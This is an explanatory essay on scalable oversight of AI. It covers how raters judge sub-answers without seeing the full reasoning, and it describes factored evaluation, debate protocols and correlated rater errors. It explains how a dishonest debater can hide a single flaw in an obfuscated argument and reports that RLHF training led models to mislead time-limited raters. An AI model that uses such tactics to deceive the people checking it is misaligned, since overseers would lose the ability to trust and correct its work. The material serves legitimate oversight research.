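# Human judgement of machine-written sub-answers when the full reasoning is hidden

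## Why a rater sees only part of the work

Many questions are too big for one person to answer or even check, so a common approach is to split the work among contributors. Each contributor returns a sub-answer, which is an answer to one piece of the question that others use to answer the whole. AI systems can write many sub-answers quickly, but people often still decide which ones to accept. A person who scores or accepts an answer is a rater. A rater's verdict on one piece of work, made without seeing the rest, is a local judgement.

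Local judgements are appealing because they take little effort. But a rater who sees only a fragment may have little to go on except how plausible it sounds. Researchers have run experiments to find out how often that happens, and the same problem arises daily on the social network X, where volunteers rate notes written by AI.

### A market for small contributions

An early proposal, Ought's *Dialog Markets*, illustrates most of the problem. Ought is a nonprofit that set out to use machine learning to help people think through vague questions, such as how to find a better job or what to do about nuclear weapons. The person with the question sees an ordinary chat on a phone. A shared plain-language document behind the chat, called the workspace, holds notes on the conversation so far, points to weigh and things to look into. People, learning algorithms and rule-based bots (simple programs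 written for one narrow job) can all edit the workspace.

*Automating dialogs by learning cognitive actions on a shared workspace*, a companion post by Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller (2017), describes work done through small edits to a shared workspace. A typical step adds, moves or deletes a note, or waits for somebody else to act. One bot might only turn the user's internet address into a location. Steps only occasionally send the user a message, so the user never sees most of the work behind the advice.

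Users pledge money towards their questions, and the market divides it according to how helpful each edit was, so somebody has to judge the edits. Ought's *Markets for microtasks with uncertain rewards* gives the example of a person who sets aside $100 to improve a Wikipedia page and finds about 500 edits at the end of the month. That averages 20 cents an edit, far less than it would cost to study each one properly.

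Ought's first answer is to evaluate only a few edits, but in depth. The payer evaluates each edit with a small probability ε, pays r/ε if the evaluation finds the edit to be worth r, and pays nothing for edits that aren't evaluated. The expected payment is ε × r/ε = r, so on average people earn what their work was worth, and the payer can reduce the cost of evaluation as far as they like by lowering ε. But the payments vary widely. If ε is one in a hundred, an edit worth 20 cents earns $20 once in a hundred times and otherwise nothing, and few people want to work on those terms.

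The refinement is to train a model on the edits that people did evaluate and have it predict the value of the rest. It uses easily obtained features, such as who wrote the edit, what that contributor earned before and how other participants voted. Ought expected the predictions to rely mostly on such metadata at first, and less on the content of the edit. It also warned that if long comments tend to earn high ratings and the market pays for length, contributors will soon write long, bad comments. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the rule that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control behaviour.

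Even the deep evaluation need not come from one person who has considered everything. Ought suggests opening a new dialog on how much to pay for the contribution and using the same process to answer that question. People and bots would split up the evaluation as they did the original question, so the raters at the bottom of the breakdown would again see only pieces.

Payments in this market depend on raters' verdicts. They influence what goes into the answer, because people and bots add the kinds of note that pay enough to be worthwhile. The payments are also the reward signal that trains the bots, so when a rater wrongly accepts a bot's bad note, that bot becomes more likely to write similar notes in other conversations.

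### Checking neither the outcome nor the reasoning

Stuhlmüller put the difficulty more sharply in a 2019 talk, which he wrote up as Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*. In his example, a person who wears glasses wonders whether to have laser eye surgery. Plenty of experts, human or machine, could help, but suppose they aim only to get a high score from the person for their answers. One says no, because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another says yes, because over ten years the surgery saves more money and time than it takes. The person has to decide which answer to reward.

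Some tasks can be judged by their results. For example, anyone can count the territory at the end of a game of Go. The answer to the surgery question cannot be checked this way, because the consequences take years to appear and are hard to interpret when they do. The asker could instead examine how the expert reached the answer. But people consult experts because experts have more knowledge, context or capacity, so the asker cannot easily check the full reasoning either.

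Ought's proposed solution is factored evaluation, which judges an answer to a hard question by splitting the judgement into smaller questions that different people answer. The asker can't tell which surgery advice is better, but can tell which of two answers correctly lists the factors discussed in the ten most relevant Reddit posts. Suppose one expert replies "appearance, cost, risk of complications" and the other "fraud, cancer risk". The asker reads the posts and rewards the better summary. A similar question about a recent clinical trial gives a second list. The asker can then use both lists to judge answers about which factors ought to matter, which is a harder question, and from there work up to the decision itself. The method needs good verdicts on the smallest questions, and those verdicts must combine into a good verdict on the original answer.

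The same talk included a demonstration about Project Habakkuk, a British plan from the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp. The judge had to decide, without reading the Wikipedia article on the plan, whether it could have worked. Two experts who had read the article gave opposing answers. One had been told to be accurate and honest, and the other, as Stuhlmüller explained to a questioner, to trick the judge with something plausible but wrong. Ought asked its audience to imagine the two answers as samples from a language model. The judge's choice would then do both jobs from the market, selecting the answer and rewarding the model for it.

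### What can be missing

A rater who sees only part of the work may lack the source material, the other pieces of the work, or the reasoning behind the piece being rated. Experiments on these situations test different things.

The Habakkuk judge lacked the source material. Many later experiments copy that arrangement because it is easy to set up. The experts get an article and can quote from it, but the judge can't see it. Some tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) work this way, with a tool that confirms that each quotation appears in the article. The researchers point out that withholding the article is an artificial handicap, and that future AI systems will probably differ from people in skill as well as in what they have read.

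A rater may also not see the other pieces of the work. Ought (2020) later ran an experiment in which each participant judged one step of an argument without seeing the other steps. A step can look fine alone but be wrong in context, or the reverse. Ought's essay on markets gives the example of somebody deleting a passage from a shared document. This could be vandalism or preparation for a larger rewrite, and nobody can tell which from the deletion alone.

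Current AI models commonly write out the reasoning behind a piece as they work towards an answer, but companies mostly keep this text, called a reasoning trace, from users. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns the raw trace. Developers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes, but recent models including Claude Fable 5.2 return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy, with a summary available only on request.

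The raw trace would only partly fill the gap, because it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. An explanation written afterwards has the same problem. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, stress that whether an explanation is plausible is distinct from whether it is faithful to the process that produced the answer. "Justification" is a useful neutral word for any text offered to a rater in support of an answer, whether or not that text produced the answer. A rater can read a long justification and still have no access to the real reasoning, but can check whether the justification holds up as an argument.

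A rater may also see everything and still fail because they lack skill or time. Some tasks in Kenton and colleagues' study are mathematics or logic problems with no article to withhold, and the judge is a weaker model than the ones it judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), raters had the whole source text, about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) on average, but only three minutes to decide.

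### Training on verdicts, and attempts to improve them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard form of the training loop that Ought had in mind, trains a model to produce what raters score highly. Developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model (the reward model) to imitate those ratings, and then adjust the first model until its outputs score well with the second. Wen and colleagues separate three quantities that this process can confuse: whether the output is correct, whether a rater with limited time approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training optimizes the reward model's score. Because the reward model learns from raters, it reproduces their weaknesses, such as a preference for assertive or wordy answers, and a model under training can score higher by exploiting those weaknesses without becoming more correct.

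Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. Factored evaluation is one such method. Testing these methods is difficult because the experimenter must know the right answer to score the raters. The usual solution is "sandwiching", which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes as a set-up in which a non-expert judges, a more capable AI system does the task, and an expert supplies the reference answer that the experimenter uses to score them both.

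In debate, two AI systems or people argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018, hoping that the best strategy for both sides would be to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. The judge may see the whole exchange without seeing how the debaters think. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, each AI debater wrote private reasoning first, and the judge saw only the argument that followed.

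Experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can ask questions but hears no opponent. Experimenters usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues describe this as a worst-case imitation of RLHF, in which feedback does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and they admit that the even split probably makes consultancy an easy baseline for debate to beat. But consultancy resembles ordinary life more than debate does. Zhang and colleagues observe that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a consultancy judge, though a commercial chatbot is presumably wrong less than half the time.

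### Counting the mistakes

How often a model is wrong matters a great deal for measuring raters. In an invented case, a rater looks at 100 sub-answers, of which 80 are right.

| | Rater accepts | Rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-answer is right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Sub-answer is wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

A false positive is a wrong answer that a rater accepts as right, and this rater produced eight. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts, which is 8 out of 20, or 40%. False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is 8 out of 80, or 10%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The rater accepted 72 right answers and rejected 12 wrong ones, so 84 of the 100 verdicts were correct, or 84%.

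Another rater who accepts everything without reading it would be accurate 80% of the time, only four points behind the first rater, despite catching no errors. The comparison becomes less favourable to the first rater as the model improves. The next table keeps the first rater's habits fixed (accepting 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones) and changes only the share of answers that are right.

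| Share of answers that are right | Accuracy, first rater | Accuracy, accepts everything | False trust, first rater | False trust, accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 31% | 50% |
| 80% | 84% | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| 95% | 88.5% | 95% | 2% | 5% |

When more than about 86% of the answers are right, the rater who reads nothing is more accurate than the first rater, who then rejects more right answers than wrong ones. The false-positive rates stay at 40% for the first rater and 100% for the other regardless of how many answers are right, so they show better than accuracy does whether a rater catches errors. The share of right answers accepted also matters, because a useless rater who rejects everything has a false-positive rate of zero.

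This is why Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave each participant four right answers and four wrong ones. They reason that with a nearly perfect model, every kind of explanation would seem to work, whether or not people were evaluating anything. But because of the even split, the resulting false-trust figures do not carry over to ordinary use. A rater with 31% false trust in such an experiment would have about 2% with a model that is right 95% of the time, without becoming any more discerning.

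Adding raters helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose eleven people each accept 40% of wrong answers and the majority decides. The group accepts about 25% of wrong answers if their mistakes are independent, but still accepts 40% if all eleven accept the same ones. Correlated errors are mistakes that several raters or models tend to make on the same items. A well-written wrong answer is likely to cause them because every rater reads the same persuasive text.

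## Theory: when correct judgements of the parts give a correct judgement of the whole

A verdict built from local judgements depends on how good those judgements are and on the rule that combines them. The simplest rule accepts a claim only if raters accept every step of the argument for it. This rule is strict even with sound arguments, because it rejects the claim if raters wrongly reject a single step.

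### Accepting every step

Suppose that a rater accepts 90% of sound steps and that verdicts on different steps are independent. A sound five-step argument then passes with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. A sound twenty-step argument passes only 12% of the time. For 90% of sound twenty-step arguments to pass, raters would have to accept 99.5% of sound steps.

Suppose one of the five steps is flawed and the rater misses the flaw 40% of the time. The false claim passes if the rater accepts the four sound steps and the flawed one, which happens with probability 0.9⁴ × 0.4, or about 26%.

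A rater who judged the whole argument at once, accepting 90% of sound arguments and 40% of flawed ones, would let more false claims through but reject far fewer sound arguments. In both cases a sound argument is 2.25 times as likely to pass as a flawed one, so false trust is 31% if half of the arguments are sound. The ratio is still 2.25 with twenty steps. Splitting an argument into pieces therefore doesn't make acceptance more trustworthy if raters are as error-prone on each piece as they were on the whole.

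Zhang and colleagues find a similar trade-off in their theory of a person who questions an AI system about a claim. The person makes a series of checks, rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it once enough have passed. Each extra check is another chance to expose a false claim, but also another point at which the person may wrongly reject a true one. It also leaves less time and attention for the other checks.

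The theory requires each check to have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the AI system answers. In one of the researchers' examples, a conference organiser looks for conflicts in a schedule by checking requirements at random. If there are 40 requirements and one conflict, the organiser must check 38 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it, only two fewer than checking them all.

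Some claims allow much better checks. To test a claimed product of two matrices (tables of numbers), a person can multiply the original matrices and the claimed product by the same random list of zeros and ones, then compare the results. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time, so it passes five tests at most about 3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which five of these tests meet their targets for both kinds of error, while multiplying the matrices directly with the same effort does not. They assumed how demanding each task would be for a person, so the example illustrates the theory but doesn't test it.

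### Voting and shared mistakes

Another way to combine judgements is to ask several people the same question and take the majority answer. If five raters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. With 101 raters, the figures become about 98% and 2%. Voting strengthens whatever tendency the raters already have, so when a wrong answer sounds better than the right one, the majority is wrong more often than a single rater.

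With voting, long sound arguments can still pass despite raters' occasional mistakes. If five independent raters vote on each step, and each accepts 90% of sound steps, the majority accepts 99.1% of them. A sound twenty-step argument then passes 84% of the time instead of 12%. But the majority still accepts a flawed step 32% of the time, and a twenty-step argument with one such step now passes 27% of the time, up from 5%. Sound arguments are now about three times as likely to pass as flawed ones, compared with just over twice as likely without voting, which is a modest improvement given that each argument needs a hundred verdicts instead of twenty.

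These figures assume that raters make their mistakes independently. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examine what happens otherwise, using pairs of AI models that check the same claims. If the two checkers have false-positive rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their mistakes, the share of false claims that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

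The first term is the overlap expected if the errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. With false-positive rates of 10% and 5%, two independent checkers would both accept 0.5% of false claims. If the second checker errs only where the first does, they both accept 5%, ten times as many, even though their individual error rates are the same as before.

Gorbett and colleagues measured this overlap for 15 openly available models on five sets of true and false statements. After an adjustment for the models' tendency to answer yes, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false statements on average, compared with the 9.3% expected if their mistakes were independent. The researchers also tried reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity instead of their answers. The share of false statements accepted by both models fell to 9.1%, but almost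 entirely because these readings were more accurate. Mistakes in the readings were at least as correlated as mistakes in the answers.

Choosing checkers from different model families is a common precaution, but it helped little. With one method of reading the internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but joint acceptance was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another method, joint acceptance was slightly higher across families. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a 2026 result by Kohli, in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

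A judge can catch some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72, and both also accept that 61 is the greater number, they must share an error, because the statements contradict each other. But if both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one, the judge can't tell their agreement from agreement on the truth.

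The models in this study gave yes-or-no verdicts without reasoning first. People may share mistakes to a different degree, but the formula still applies to them.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

People can judge each step of an argument very accurately and still reach a wrong conclusion if the argument is so long that its one flaw is hard to find. Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe this in *Debate update*, which tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the opponent could not locate, even though both debaters knew that the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

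The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody had found. A quick mathematical test shows that the number has smaller factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this picks some number X and claims that there is no factor below X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to make progress on factoring the number to know which. The dishonest debater can then keep dividing each range into smaller ones. A rater who examines one small range will almost certainly find nothing wrong with the claim about it.

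A debater can use formal logic to defend a false statement F. They choose a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and claim both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which claim to attack.

The debater then defends each claim in the same way, with a new uncertain statement each time. After two rounds there are four claims, and after ten there are 1,024, and exactly one is still false. A rater who accepts all 1,024 judges 99.9% of them correctly but is still wrong about F.

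A judge who distrusts long arguments in which every step must hold will also distrust honest arguments of that form. A dishonest debater can always claim that an honest argument contains a mistake without saying where, and to the judge this looks the same as an honest debater failing to locate a real mistake. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single small step to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

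An expert may sense that an argument is suspicious, but often from experience that is hard to convey to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano concluded that an argument deserves trust only if a random search would be likely to find a flaw if the conclusion were wrong. This holds if the argument is fairly small, or if it would take many flaws to overturn the conclusion.

The evidence came from a limited set of physics problems, with no systematic test of whether other experts could find the hidden errors. The logical construction doesn't depend on those experiments, but it remains uncertain how often such arguments would arise in practice.

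### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

In the debates that Barnes and Christiano studied, the honest debater had to point to the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that removes this burden. One AI system, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, Bob, only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then disputes one of Bob's estimates as too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one small enough for a person to judge.

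Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob's estimate is, and she gains only if she correctly says whether it is too high or too low. Suppose she splits a false claim into 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point and she gains very little. If she hides the flaw among another 100 pieces in the next round, Bob's error shrinks to about 0.01 percentage points.

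Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with reviewing computer code. A reviewer who can't find a bug can still see where bugs are likely and ask for tests. A programmer whose code works can supply enough tests to be convincing, even if no single test is conclusive.

The protocol requires honest arguments to be stable. A breakdown is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each sub-answer has at most a small probability ε of being wrong. Without this condition, Bob could defeat a correct argument by casting slight doubt on every part of it. The protocol may therefore reject a true claim if the only arguments for it are unstable, but an honest Bob can still win on average against false claims.

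That guarantee covers the average over many questions, so individual verdicts may still be wrong. The original proof contained an error in the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and joined as co-authors on the corrected July 2026 version. They and Jonah Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees.

### How much depends on each piece

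In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice again breaks the claim into subclaims, but now she also commits to an answer for each one. Bob either objects that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random for further debate.

In one example, an AI system called Alice defends an assumption in a social science paper. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of the published papers on the topic are correct and support it. Suppose there are 90 papers and Alice says that 60 of them meet both conditions. If the assumption fails the test, at most 45 papers do, so at least 15 of her 60 answers are false. Bob can check one of the 60 at random and have at least a one in four chance of catching a lie, even if he has no idea which papers she lied about.

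But Alice might claim only a bare majority, as in Li and colleagues' example of 50 supporting papers out of 99. A single false answer among the 50 could then overturn the conclusion, so Bob would have to check them all.

These examples depend on fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. A set of sub-answers is a sensitive block if reversing all of them would change the conclusion. Suppose each sub-answer has a weight of zero or more, and the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. ρ is the smallest total weight that all the sub-answers can have under these conditions. With 60 supporting papers out of 90, every sensitive block contains at least 15 of the 60. The conditions are therefore met if each of the 60 has a weight of 1/15 and the other 30 have a weight of zero, which gives ρ = 60/15 = 4.

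Bob picks each sub-answer with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false sub-answers must form a sensitive block, because correcting them would change the conclusion. The weights in that block sum to at least 1, and all the weights sum to ρ, so Bob picks a false sub-answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

Checking whether one paper is sound may also be a large task, so Alice may have to break up that question too. If the argument has d levels and a sensitivity of ρ at each, Bob's chance of following a lie through every level is at least 1/ρᵈ. The number of debates needed to catch a lie reliably therefore grows in proportion to ρᵈ. The table shows this for 90 subclaims at each level.

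| Subclaims that Alice says are true, out of 90 | Fewest lies needed if the majority claim is false | Sensitivity (ρ) | ρ³, for three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 45 | 2 | 8 |
| 60 | 15 | 4 | 64 |
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 46 | 1 | 46 | 97,336 |

With a sensitivity (ρ) of 4 and three levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in each debate, so about 190 debates give him a 95% chance of catching one. If each level has 90 steps, the full breakdown has 90³, or 729,000, pieces at the bottom. But under the rule that every step must hold, one lie is always enough to change the answer, so ρ equals the number of steps. Then ρ³ is also 729,000, and random checking saves no work over checking every piece.

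Unlike the 2025 protocol, the newer one works for each individual question and makes honesty the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions can do fundamentally better on the same breakdown. The ρᵈ penalty comes from the structure of the argument, so better debate rules won't remove it.

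This leaves out many correct arguments, including most mathematical proofs, which a single wrong step can invalidate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using software to check the mathematical steps and debate to handle claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

A second debater may be unnecessary for stable problems, where the result would still hold if a small share of the human answers were wrong. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show in *How to Avoid Debate* that a person can check a single AI system on such problems by sampling. If the result would hold despite changes to one answer in twenty, the number of answers to check is on the order of twenty, multiplied by factors that depend on the protocol and the desired certainty. Unlike Li and colleagues' method, this one needs a complete plan of the computation before checking begins.

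Chen and colleagues argue that stability is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every one of their answers isn't very meaningful. They suggest that many tasks could be made stable by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. A majority vote removes only the mistakes that people don't share.

### Who checks the smallest piece

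In all of these debate protocols, a person eventually answers a small question, and the basic proofs assume that this answer is correct. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice wins the final round if her answer matches the human judgement. If people reliably accept a plausible wrong answer, the protocol therefore rewards her for giving it.

A weaker assumption is that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explores using this assumption in a debate where Bob may overrule the human answer on a limited share of questions, and Alice wins only if her argument still holds after he does so. In theory, if the debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can then win only with arguments that hold despite that many human errors.

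It is hard to decide which questions to count when measuring how often people are wrong. They might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but debaters choose what to ask, and training could lead them to the unusual questions that people get wrong. At that rate, a debater who can choose from a thousand ordinary questions would have about ten mistakes to exploit, so a low average error rate would offer little protection.

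*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), also from the institute, makes a broader case against relying on correct answers to the smallest sub-questions. It considers a future where AI agents do much of the research on making AI systems safe, and people must decide from that research whether the next system is safe to use. One subtask might be to judge how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the next system. This question is smaller than whether that system is safe, but experts could still disagree about it, and there is no obvious way to split it further into simple factual checks.

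Training may also make the remaining errors harder to spot. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and raters miss 40 of them. If training on the raters' verdicts removes exactly the 60 they catch, their false-positive rate (the share of errors they miss) rises from 40% to 100%. Real training is unlikely to remove exactly those errors, but Wen and colleagues found an effect in this direction in their experiments. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make kinds of mistakes that people don't expect, and may produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. A false-positive rate measured on human errors could therefore be a poor guide to the rate on AI errors.

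Their other main concern is correlation between the pieces of evidence. They imagine ten papers that each suggest the next AI system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, the probability that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on one assumption about how AI systems work, and that assumption has a 20% chance of being wrong, there is a 20% chance that they all mislead together. The uncertainty stated in each paper may be correct, and the error comes only from combining the papers as if they were independent.

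Low sensitivity doesn't protect against errors that the papers share. A few scattered mistakes won't overturn a majority of 60 papers out of 90, and random checks will catch Alice if she lies about many of them. But if the papers share a faulty method that raters don't recognise as faulty, every check will pass. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain, correlated answers. One idea they propose testing is to have an AI agent condense a large body of research into a few new results that people could examine properly, leaving less to combine.

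They don't conclude that splitting is useless. It can help even if no piece is easy, as long as people judge each piece more reliably than they would judge the whole. The five-step argument gives an idea of how much more reliably. A rater who judges the whole argument at once accepts 90% of sound arguments and 40% of flawed ones. If raters instead judge each step, and accept 98% of sound steps and only 20% of flawed ones, a sound five-step argument still passes 90% of the time, while an argument with one flawed step passes 18% of the time. To lose no more sound arguments than before, the raters have to cut their mistakes on sound steps from 10% to about 2%. Longer arguments would require a larger improvement. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far the pieces of safety research are easier to judge than the whole.

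## Experiments with people alone: judging one step of an argument

Between 2018 and the end of 2019, Ought tested these ideas with people. Machine learning systems were not yet good enough at open-ended reasoning, so people played every part, including the experts whom AI systems would eventually replace.

The earliest trials split the work of answering a question among several people. In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI (an AI safety research institute) and similar organisations. They mostly worked on reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, and usually had 90 seconds for each small piece. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours. In a parallel trial, participants passed mathematical programming puzzles from one to the next in ten-minute turns.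 They made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles and solved four. Participants found it hard to trust work inherited from strangers, and their distrust was partly justified because earlier participants sometimes introduced bugs.

The 90-second limit made people frantic, so Ought came to prefer limiting how many characters they could read. In March 2019, Ought also switched from splitting up the work of answering questions to splitting up the work of evaluating answers. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a finished Sudoku, and it lets people use an expert's answer without rebuilding it from small pieces.

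### A judge, two experts and 650 characters

In the 2019 game, a judge had to decide what a reviewer for the music website Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters of the review, about a hundred words, and so never the whole text. As in the Habakkuk demonstration, two experts with access to the whole text offered competing answers, and only one expert was honest. Neither could lie about quotations or their position in the text, so the judge could rely on those.

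The judge could ask up to six questions before deciding, and each question started a new round. The experts gave rival answers to it, and a different judge chose between them. That judge could also ask questions, which went to other judges, until one chose an answer without asking anything. The final verdict on the review therefore rested on choices by people who had each read very little of it. According to *Progress Update October 2019*, more than 60 participants worked a total of more than 150 hours a week.

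Ought concluded that it had not yet shown that the method works reliably, even for these reading questions. It did not report how often the honest expert won, so it is hard to tell how close the method came to that standard.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the work in the Alignment Newsletter, wrote that the honest answer should ideally win however capable the malicious expert is, but that human players may not find the best deceptions. Ought therefore gave the malicious expert many advantages. These make honest wins more impressive, but losses harder to interpret, because the rules may have caused them. Shah thought the experiments were still too exploratory to support any big conclusions.

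Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as more people tried to win. Players found some tactics, but many suited only Pitchfork reviews and the rules of the game. Ought wanted strategies that would work on other questions, but its own staff also found these hard to invent. One candidate was to split each answer into separate claims and ask for evidence for each. Another was to ask the experts how to decide between the answers and follow that procedure. A third was to have the experts write out complete arguments in a standard format at the start, which judges would then check. Ought thought none was sufficient alone, but its next experiment resembled the third.

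Malicious experts also won some games because participants made avoidable mistakes, such as misreading the question or the text. Ought's remedy was to give the same subtask to several people and take a vote.

The games also became too large to finish, and an unfinished game can't show whether a strategy leads to the right answer. If every judge used all six questions, there would be 216 judges three rounds down. In one extreme case, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions for more than two months without reaching a verdict on the original question.

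Ought therefore introduced a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the experts agree to explore a single line of questions and yield to each other on everything else. This leaves one judge three rounds down instead of as many as 216. But the honest expert must know which line of questions leads to the flaw, and in Barnes and Christiano's physics debates the honest side often couldn't tell.

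Ought also stopped relying on players to invent strategies. Its staff would devise them, and would test them on simple arguments first.

### One step of an argument about a film

In January 2020 Ought published an experiment on short written arguments. An expert read a randomly chosen film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The claim could be true or false, but the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using several subclaims, each supported by quotations from the review. A second expert who had read the review added rebuttals, which also had to be quotations from it.

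Each rater judged a single step without seeing the review or the other steps. Some raters saw the main claim, the subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely the subclaim was. They gave a percentage and explained it in writing.

At least four people judged each step. Ought pooled their estimates into one figure per step and accepted the main claim only if every figure was above a threshold.

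The analysis covers 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. They had 207 steps, or about four each. Ought collected 2,722 judgements. Of these, 1,552 were about the full arguments, which Ought called depth two. The rest were about two simpler versions, the claim alone (depth zero) and the claim with quotations for and against it but no subclaims (depth one).

At depth zero, raters did no better than chance. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims. When they had to choose between true and false, they correctly judged 20 of the 51 claims that Ought originally collected. They evidently couldn't tell from the wording which claims were false, so any later success probably came from the arguments.

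With the most favourable way of pooling the estimates, the depth-two arguments led raters to accept 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. Precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, was 0.91, so false trust was 9%. Recall, the share of true claims accepted, was 0.42. Accuracy was 0.69, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every claim.

### How the pooling rule changed the result

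The result depends on two numbers that Ought chose after seeing the data. The first is the percentile used to pool the raters' estimates. A lower percentile gives a pooled figure closer to the lowest estimate. If four raters give a step 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 50th percentile is 25%, the 25th is 17.5% and the 1st is 10.3%. The second number is the threshold that the pooled figure must exceed.

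The most favourable setting combined the 1st percentile with a threshold of 23%. This nearly gives every rater a veto, because one estimate well below 23% on any step is enough to reject the whole claim. The average depth-two argument received about 32 judgements, so it had about that many chances to be rejected.

Ought used a different setting to study the mistakes, with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. Under this setting, a step passes if roughly three-quarters of raters think its claim is more likely true than false. The table compares four settings. Ought reported the rates, and the counts for the last three settings can be calculated from them.

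| Pooling rule (percentile, threshold) | True claims accepted, of 24 | False claims accepted, of 25 | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-veto (1st, 23%) | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Near-veto, higher threshold (1st, 29%) | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Three-quarters (25th, 50%) | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Median (50th, 75%) | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

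Every row uses the same judgements from the same people, yet moving from the near-veto rule at 23% to the three-quarters rule raises the false-positive rate from 4% to 32% and false trust from 9% to 40%. The experiment can't show which of these figures someone relying on these raters should expect.

With the three-quarters rule, 29 of the 49 verdicts were correct, only four more than if Ought had rejected every claim. The rule accepted 20 claims, 12 of them true. Picking 20 of the 49 claims at random would give at least 12 true ones about one time in six, so the result is weak evidence that raters could tell true claims from false ones.

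The near-veto result looks much stronger, because a random choice of 11 claims would include ten or more true ones only about twice in a thousand tries. That calculation assumes the rule was fixed in advance, but Ought searched for the combination with the highest recall among those with a precision above 80%. Such a search can find a combination that looks good even if the estimates are mostly noise, and Ought reported that combinations with high precision and accuracy were sparse. Ought had set a threshold beforehand based on past work, but the new experiment differed too much from that work for the threshold to be useful. It would be better to choose the rule on one set of arguments and test it on another.

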